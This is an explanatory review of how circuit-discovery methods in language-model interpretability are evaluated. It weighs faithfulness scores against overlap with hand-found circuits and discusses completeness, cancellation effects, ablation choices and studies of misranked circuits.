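Gupta and colleagues measured how clearly components inside a circuit differ from those outside it in their effect on the answer. In their trained IOI model, swapping a typical component of the circuit made the answer wrong 99% of the time, while swapping a component outside it almost never did. They ran the same test on GPT-2 small with the hand-found IOI circuit, leaving out MLP 0. The error rate averaged 2.8% for components in the circuit and 0.9% for the others, and some components outside the circuit had larger effects than some inside it.

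The InterpBench paper describes its benchmark as a worst-case test, arguing that a method that fails on these models won't find faithful circuits in the most advanced language models. This argument depends on the small models being easier in every respect, and their tiny gradients may make them harder for EAP. A method could therefore fail here because of how the researchers trained the models and still work elsewhere. Success is also limited evidence that a method will work on other models, because a search that can separate effects of 99% and 0% may not separate effects of 2.8% and 0.9%.

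Even in these models, the specified circuit isn't always the smallest one that works. One InterpBench model returns its input, and its circuit includes a component that could be swapped with no measurable effect on the answer. A search that leaves this component out has lower recall, although the model can do the task without the information the component carries.

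## Should faithfulness replace overlap as the standard?

Hanna and colleagues concluded in 2024 that measuring overlap is no substitute for measuring faithfulness. Their argument supports this claim well, but it gives much weaker support to the stronger claims that faithfulness should replace overlap or that a faithful circuit needs no further checks.

### The case for faithfulness

The argument has four premises:

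1. A circuit is worth studying only if it behaves like the model. If it doesn't, what researchers learn from the circuit may not be true of the model.
2. High overlap with a reference doesn't guarantee this, as the IOI circuit with 0% faithfulness showed.
3. The reference may itself be wrong.
4. Researchers can measure faithfulness without a reference.

These are good reasons to measure faithfulness every time, especially since most tasks have no hand-found circuit, so overlap can't be measured for them. But they only make faithfulness necessary, not sufficient, because a faithful circuit may still produce the model's answers in a different way from the model.

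The requirement may also be slightly too strict. EAP's circuits for subject-verb agreement failed largely because of one missing edge, and a researcher who noticed this could add the edge. A faithfulness of 0 doesn't distinguish a circuit that is one edge short from a random collection of edges.

Conmy and colleagues made part of this argument in 2023. They wanted to know whether a search finds the subgraph that runs the underlying algorithm, and whether it leaves out components that play no part. Besides testing overlap, they compared circuits by KL divergence and number of edges on one further task, induction. They pointed out that KL divergence doesn't depend on earlier work being complete or correct. And a small circuit whose outputs stay close to the model's probably contains few components that play no part.

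In induction, a model continues a pattern that appeared earlier in the text, for example by completing "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs" with "ley". The researchers studied induction in a two-layer model with only 305 edges. Among circuits with at least 20 edges, ACDC found every circuit that no other beat on both size and KL divergence. The researchers still called KL divergence an indirect measure of whether a search had found the right algorithm, and any other faithfulness score is also indirect.

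### How far practice has followed

Some recent studies choose their circuits by faithfulness. Hanna and colleagues reused their 2024 faithfulness threshold of 0.85 in the 2025 study of formal and functional tasks, and Kisako and colleagues used the same threshold in 2026 for some of their comparisons.

In *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026) applied the threshold to a task with no reference circuit. They tested whether models predict a person or a thing as the next word. "The victim was examined by the" should be followed by a person, while "The victim was blinded by the" should be followed by a thing. The metric was the average logit of 400 to 450 nouns for people minus the average logit of a similar number of nouns for things.

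The smallest EAP-IG circuit with at least 85% faithfulness had 1.74% of the edges in Qwen 3 4B. In GPT-2 small, Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 3 4B, it had between 7% and 13%.

These studies don't show that the whole field has changed its standard. Pezzelle also co-wrote the 2024 paper, and other recent work, such as PAHQ and S³martCirc, still measures overlap with the IOI circuit.

A fixed faithfulness threshold can also correspond to very different shares of the model's logit difference on different tasks. On IOI, a circuit with a faithfulness of 0.85 has a logit difference of about 3.23, which is 85% of the model's 3.80. On Gender-Bias, GPT-2 small's logit difference averages 0.88 on the clean prompts and −3.22 on the corrupted ones, a gap of 4.10. A circuit that gave "she" and "he" equal logits would score 3.22 / 4.10, or about 0.79. A circuit that just reached 0.85 would have a logit difference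 of about 0.27, less than a third of the model's.

Faithfulness scores also depend on the choice of prompts. Punzo and colleagues kept only the prompt pairs on which a model showed the expected preference, about half of the 9,532, and then dropped those with small margins. Their scores therefore can't measure whether a circuit reproduces the model's mistakes, something the IOI reference circuit mostly failed to do.

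They also describe patching clean signals into a corrupted run, which can let clean information bypass the circuit. Their 85% may therefore be easier to reach than the 85% in the 2024 paper.

### A faithful circuit can be incomplete

The Hypernymy circuit from EAP-IG with KL divergence is suspicious because it beat the circuits built from true patching scores, which EAP-IG only approximates. It may have done so by leaving out heads that lower the model's performance.

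Suppose some heads together add 5 to the logit difference and others together subtract 1, so the model's total is 4. A circuit with 80% of the positive contribution and none of the negative contribution also has a total of 4, so its faithfulness is 1 despite the missing heads.

To reduce this risk, Hanna and colleagues ranked edges by absolute score. They wanted to prove that the resulting circuits were complete but found this hard to test.

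The completeness test that Wang, Variengien and colleagues ran on the IOI circuit comes from a formal definition. Let M be the model, C the circuit and F the score on the task. For every set K of components in C, the difference

|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

should be small. For the 26-head IOI circuit, this means checking 2²⁶ sets, or about 67 million, so Wang's team tested only a sample of them. Hanna and colleagues add that it isn't clear how to choose a sensible sample.

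Niels and Iván, who examined these definitions in a 2023–24 research training programme, give an example of what the test can find. Node A does half of a task and node B₁ does the other half. Node B₂ can replace B₁, but B₁ suppresses B₂ while B₁ is active. The circuit with A and B₁ scores 1, the same as the model, so it is perfectly faithful. If we remove B₁ from both, the circuit's score falls to 0.5 but the model's stays at 1 because B₂ takes over, so the circuit is incomplete.

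They think people could reasonably disagree about whether a circuit should include its backups. Someone who wants to know how the model normally does the task may not need B₂, but someone who wants to disable the behaviour does, because B₂ would still do half of the task if A and B₁ were removed.

They also object that the completeness test isn't separate from faithfulness. When K is empty, the difference is the gap between the circuit's score and the model's, so every unfaithful circuit is incomplete by definition. A poor completeness score therefore doesn't show whether the circuit needs more components or fewer.

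A stricter faithfulness score helps somewhat with incompleteness. A missing component is less likely to go undetected if the circuit has to match the model's full output distribution on each prompt than if it only has to match an average logit difference.

Conmy and colleagues also found KL divergence easier to search with. When they had ACDC match the model's logit difference instead, the results were unstable. A component that lowers the logit difference looks harmful when the circuit's logit difference is below the model's and useful when it is above, so what ACDC kept depended on the order of its tests. In one run of an early version that maximized the logit difference, the circuit's value ranged from 1.5 to 5.0. But the suspicious Hypernymy circuit came from a search that used KL divergence, so KL divergence doesn't guarantee completeness.

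### Cancellation and scrambled networks

A search that trains a mask to select which components to keep can exploit cases where the effects of removing different components cancel out.

Niels and Iván describe a model in which node A does the whole task, while two other nodes always output +1 and −1. The model adds all three outputs. Removing both constant nodes changes nothing, but removing only one makes the answer wrong. The circuit with all three nodes and the circuit with A alone are both faithful and complete.

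The larger circuit is also minimal by the IOI paper's definition, which requires each node to matter on its own, possibly after some of the others are removed. Both constant nodes meet this requirement. Niels and Iván conclude that a test of minimality should try removing groups of nodes.

Leaving out the two constant nodes does no harm here because they always cancel. But a search over many components can also find sets whose effects cancel only on the prompts and metric it was given. Suppose 20 components each change the logit difference by a random amount between −1 and 1, and the effects add up. Of the roughly one million ways to choose which components to remove, several thousand would come within 0.01 of a typical target near the middle of the possible range. Finding one of these would match the model's average but reveal little about how the model works.

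Conmy and colleagues tested for a related problem with what they called reset networks. They shuffled the weights inside the trained induction model's attention heads, which destroyed its ability to do the task but kept properties such as the average size of the activations in each layer. They then ran each search on the scrambled network to find a circuit whose output was close to that of the original network. Since the scrambled network can't do induction, a search that succeeds has found a circuit for a behaviour that network doesn't have.

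All the methods got much closer to the original output on the trained network than on the scrambled one, so they were detecting real structure. But HISP and subnetwork probing (SP) also made progress on the scrambled network when they replaced signals with zeros, and SP did so to some extent with corrupted values too. Conmy and colleagues concluded that these methods were somewhat more prone to finding circuits that don't exist.

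This is a problem for faithfulness as a standard, but researchers can measure it by running the same search on a scrambled network as a control. If the circuits found there are nearly as faithful as those found in the trained network, the search's faithfulness scores are weak evidence.

Punzo and colleagues report that their circuits scored at least 85 percentage points higher on faithfulness than random circuits of the same size. This shows that not just any set of edges that large would work. But nobody optimized the random circuits, so the comparison can't show how much of the score comes from searching for edges that happen to fit.

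Testing on new prompts also helps, because a cancellation that depends on particular prompts should disappear on others. But this won't detect a cancellation that holds for every prompt of the same type.

### The choice of ablation

In 2024, Hanna and colleagues expected mean ablation and corrupted values to give similar faithfulness scores, but the IOI reference circuit later scored much higher under mean ablation.

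The choice of ablation can also change which of two circuits looks better. Geng and colleagues compared pairs of equal-sized circuits made by editing the Greater-Than reference. They ranked each pair by KL divergence and by how often the circuits gave valid years. When both measures used resample ablation, the rankings conflicted in 4.4% of pairs. When they switched only KL divergence to zero ablation, the rankings conflicted in 53.4%, so KL divergence was no better than chance at identifying the circuit that gave more valid years.

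If different ablations define different tasks, as Miller and colleagues argue, researchers should always report which ablation produced a faithfulness score. The choice of ablation matters less when a circuit scores well with several reasonable ones. If it scores well with only one, researchers can still use the circuit, but only to study the task defined by that ablation.

Overlap doesn't avoid the problem, because it depends on the ablations behind both the search and the reference.

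### Can faithfulness prefer the worse circuit?

Geng and colleagues made the most direct challenge to faithfulness in October 2026. They argue that a better search can't help if the score used to compare circuits ranks the wrong one higher. On four language-model tasks with published circuits, they found that faithfulness ranked the behaviourally worse of two discovered circuits higher in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the search method.

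They ran EAP, EAP-IG, ACDC and Edge-SP, a version of SP that chooses edges, 30 times each on IOI, Greater-Than, Docstring and the acronym task. They made every circuit the same size as the reference and removed duplicates. They scored faithfulness by KL divergence on 100 prompts. As a second test, they measured answer agreement (valid years for Greater-Than) on another 100 prompts, using resample ablation with three replacement prompts for each.

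They called a pair misranked if the circuit with the better KL divergence did worse on the second test. The table shows the share of misranked pairs for each ablation used to calculate KL divergence. The average loss, in brackets, is how many percentage points worse the preferred circuit did.

| Search method | Resample ablation | Mean ablation | Zero ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% (1.82) | 23.1% (2.59) | 44.1% (4.07) |
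| EAP-IG | 24.4% (1.10) | 46.2% (1.54) | 37.6% (1.44) |
| ACDC | 20.6% (0.87) | 25.2% (1.26) | 39.9% (1.40) |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% (1.96) | 18.8% (4.25) | 42.9% (11.75) |

#### How serious are the errors?

With resample ablation, KL divergence misranked 959 of 5,316 pairs of circuits, or 18%. In another 822 pairs, the two circuits tied on the second test, so neither choice could be wrong. Excluding these ties raises the error rate to 21%, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

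Most of the errors led to small losses. The median loss was 0.67 percentage points, and only 36 of the 959 misranked pairs had a loss of 5 points or more. Over all 5,316 pairs, the average loss from choosing by KL divergence instead of by the second test was about 0.25 points.

Some of these errors may be noise. For a task with one answer per prompt, the second test consists of 300 runs, so a median loss of 0.67 points amounts to two answers. If a circuit's true agreement rate is 95%, the rate measured in a test of this size will typically be off by one or two points. Both circuits are tested on the same prompts, which makes the comparison more precise, but a new set of 100 prompts would probably reverse the order of many of the closest pairs. Repeating the second test on new prompts would show how often its ranking of a pair changes. If it changed in, say, 15% of pairs, noise would be enough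 to explain most of the 18%.

#### Is the yardstick right?

The second test is also an ablation test that uses the same kind of replacement signals as the faithfulness score, and it differs only in the prompts and in what it measures. KL divergence compares the circuit's whole output distribution with the model's, while the second test mostly depends on the top answer. As Geng and colleagues point out, a tiny change can flip an answer when two options are nearly tied, and a large change elsewhere may not affect the answer. When the two measures disagree, it isn't obvious that the answer-based one should take priority. On IOI, a circuit that was always right would agree with GPT-2 small on more than 99% of prompts and still fail to reproduce any of the model's errors.

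This problem is greater for the mean and zero ablation results, because the second test always uses resample ablation. A high error rate in those columns shows that the ablation ranks the circuits differently from resample ablation, but not which ranking is better. If Geng and colleagues had used zero ablation for the second test, resample ablation might have looked like the unreliable one.

The most worrying result is probably the comparison between the published IOI circuit and the 30 that EAP-IG found. With resample ablation, 23 of the discovered circuits scored better than the published one on KL divergence but worse on the second test. With logit difference instead of KL divergence, only four did. A researcher who relied on KL divergence alone would usually have picked the discovered circuit, though on average EAP-IG's circuits did only about a point worse on the second test.

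#### Restoring signals from the intact model

Geng and colleagues suspect that ablation itself causes many of the errors, an effect they call context distortion. When researchers replace the signals outside a circuit, the components inside it receive unfamiliar inputs. One circuit may perform better than another on these inputs even if it is a less accurate copy of what the model normally does.

The test of this idea used 100 misranked pairs, 50 from the language-model tasks and 50 from InterpBench. Half of the pairs came from resample ablation and a quarter each from mean and zero ablation. In each pair, one circuit had to score better on KL divergence on both sets of prompts but at least 0.5 points worse on the second test.

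For each pair, they restored the intact model's signals on some of the connections outside the circuits, leaving the circuits and all other replacement signals unchanged. They grouped the connections by receiving node and tried ten random selections at each of five levels, from 80% of the groups down to 5%. If the better circuit had the lower KL divergence under a selection, they tested that selection on the second set of prompts.

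At least one selection worked on both sets in 96 of the 100 pairs. At the 80% level, 92 pairs had a successful selection, and at the 5% level, 60 did. The first successful selection at the 5% level typically restored the inputs to just one node.

This shows that the ranking can depend on a few signals outside the circuits. It is weaker evidence that those signals caused the original error, because the researchers had up to 50 attempts to reverse each ranking. If each attempt had a 10% chance of success and the attempts were independent, at least one of the 50 would succeed 99.5% of the time. Checking the successful selections on new prompts guards against a lucky choice of prompts, but not against a lucky choice of signals.

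Geng and colleagues acknowledge that they ran no matched random controls. They could apply the same procedure to pairs that KL divergence ranked correctly. If restoring signals reversed those rankings almost as often as it reversed the incorrect ones, the experiment would show only that close rankings are fragile.

Geng and colleagues point out that the restored signals may also carry information that the circuit can't compute for itself, so they don't offer restoration as a new faithfulness score. When restoring the inputs to one node is enough, the circuit may be missing something it needs. They suggest that future methods should check whether the sources of such signals belong in the circuit. A ranking error could then help show whether the circuit is complete.

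#### Would overlap choose better?

The study doesn't test overlap as an alternative, but some of its results suggest that choosing by overlap would also lead to errors. The reference has perfect overlap with itself, so a researcher who chose by overlap would always prefer it to a discovered circuit. On Docstring, the researcher would choose the reference, with 34.0% agreement, over Edge-SP's circuits, which averaged 37.2%.

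These results justify distrusting small differences in faithfulness between circuits of the same size and being especially careful with zero ablation, but they don't justify going back to overlap as the standard.

### What overlap can still add

Overlap is still useful for some questions that faithfulness can't answer.

#### A check on completeness

Hanna and colleagues suggest that overlap with hand-found circuits could measure completeness if those circuits are complete. In the example with nodes A, B₁ and B₂, the circuit with A and B₁ is perfectly faithful, but its recall is only two-thirds against a reference with all three nodes.

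Reporting recall separately for each role in the circuit would be more useful than reporting a single figure, which can be high even when a search misses every head with a particular role. For example, only two of the 26 heads in the IOI reference are negative name movers, so a search that missed both but found all the others would have a recall of 0.92.

A missing group is a reason to look more closely, but not proof of an error, since the reference may be wrong or the search may have used a different version of the task. The IOI reference also leaves out heads that help explain the model's mistakes, so perfect overlap with it wouldn't prove that a circuit is complete. Hanna and colleagues would prefer a measure of completeness that needs no reference.

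#### A check on the software

Overlap can reveal software mistakes that faithfulness can't. Suppose a program numbers attention heads from 1, while the published circuit numbers them from 0. The program may run the right heads and get a high faithfulness score, but the list of heads it reports will be wrong. Comparing the list with a well-studied circuit would expose the mistake.

Hanna and colleagues made a similar check on EAP-IG in an appendix to their paper arguing against relying on overlap. The PAHQ paper does the same for its faster version of ACDC. In both cases, the reference only had to be good enough to reveal a large, unexpected change.

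Researchers can also measure overlap between repeated runs, which requires no reference circuit. Punzo and colleagues repeated their search with three samples of prompts. Within each model, the circuits had Jaccard similarities of 0.8 to 1.0 and reached the same faithfulness at the same size. This suggests that their circuits don't depend much on the sample, though a search can make the same mistake every time.

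#### A test where the circuit is known

When researchers have built a model to follow a particular circuit, overlap directly measures whether a search has found it. Faithfulness can't measure this, since some discovered circuits on InterpBench scored higher on faithfulness than the known ones.

Because the InterpBench edge lists are uncertain, it is safer to compare nodes there, or to use compiled models.

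### Reporting several scores together

Since each score misses something, several groups of researchers have combined them.

| Study | Main checks | What they can reveal | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, Variengien and colleagues | Faithfulness, completeness and minimality | Missing backup heads and idle nodes | Groups of nodes that cancel out |
| Conmy and colleagues | KL divergence, number of edges and a search on a scrambled network | Oversized circuits and searches that find circuits where none exist | Backup components |
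| Hanna and colleagues | Faithfulness on the circuit's own task and on other tasks | Circuits that look alike but can't do each other's task | Components that lower performance |
| Punzo and colleagues | Faithfulness, random edges, repeated searches, removal of the circuit and related tasks | Unstable circuits and circuits that work only because of their size | Circuits that fit because of how the search chose their edges |

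The checks from Punzo and colleagues are the easiest to apply to a new model, because they need neither a reference circuit nor a test of millions of subsets. They also led the team to a more cautious conclusion than faithfulness alone would have. The team's circuits were sufficient and necessary for the original task but worked unevenly on related tests of animacy, so they don't claim to have found a general animacy circuit. Adding a search on a scrambled network would fill the main gap in these checks.

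Adding scores helps less if they all come from the same runs. Geng and colleagues calculated KL divergence, logit difference and probability difference for the same discovered circuits. One circuit did better than the other on the second test in 13,482 comparisons across the four language-model tasks and three ablations. In 34% of these, the worse circuit had the better KL divergence. All three scores were better for the same circuit in about half of the comparisons, and that circuit was the worse one in 21% of those cases.

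Combining different kinds of test should be more useful than combining three faithfulness formulas, because a scrambled network, new prompts and a removal test each expose a different kind of error.

Computing time may limit how many of these tests researchers can run. In Hanna and colleagues' experiments on larger models, measuring faithfulness took longer than finding the circuits with EAP or EAP-IG, and a completeness test repeats that measurement for every set of components it removes. Researchers could measure faithfulness at several circuit sizes, then run the slower tests only on the circuit they intend to interpret.
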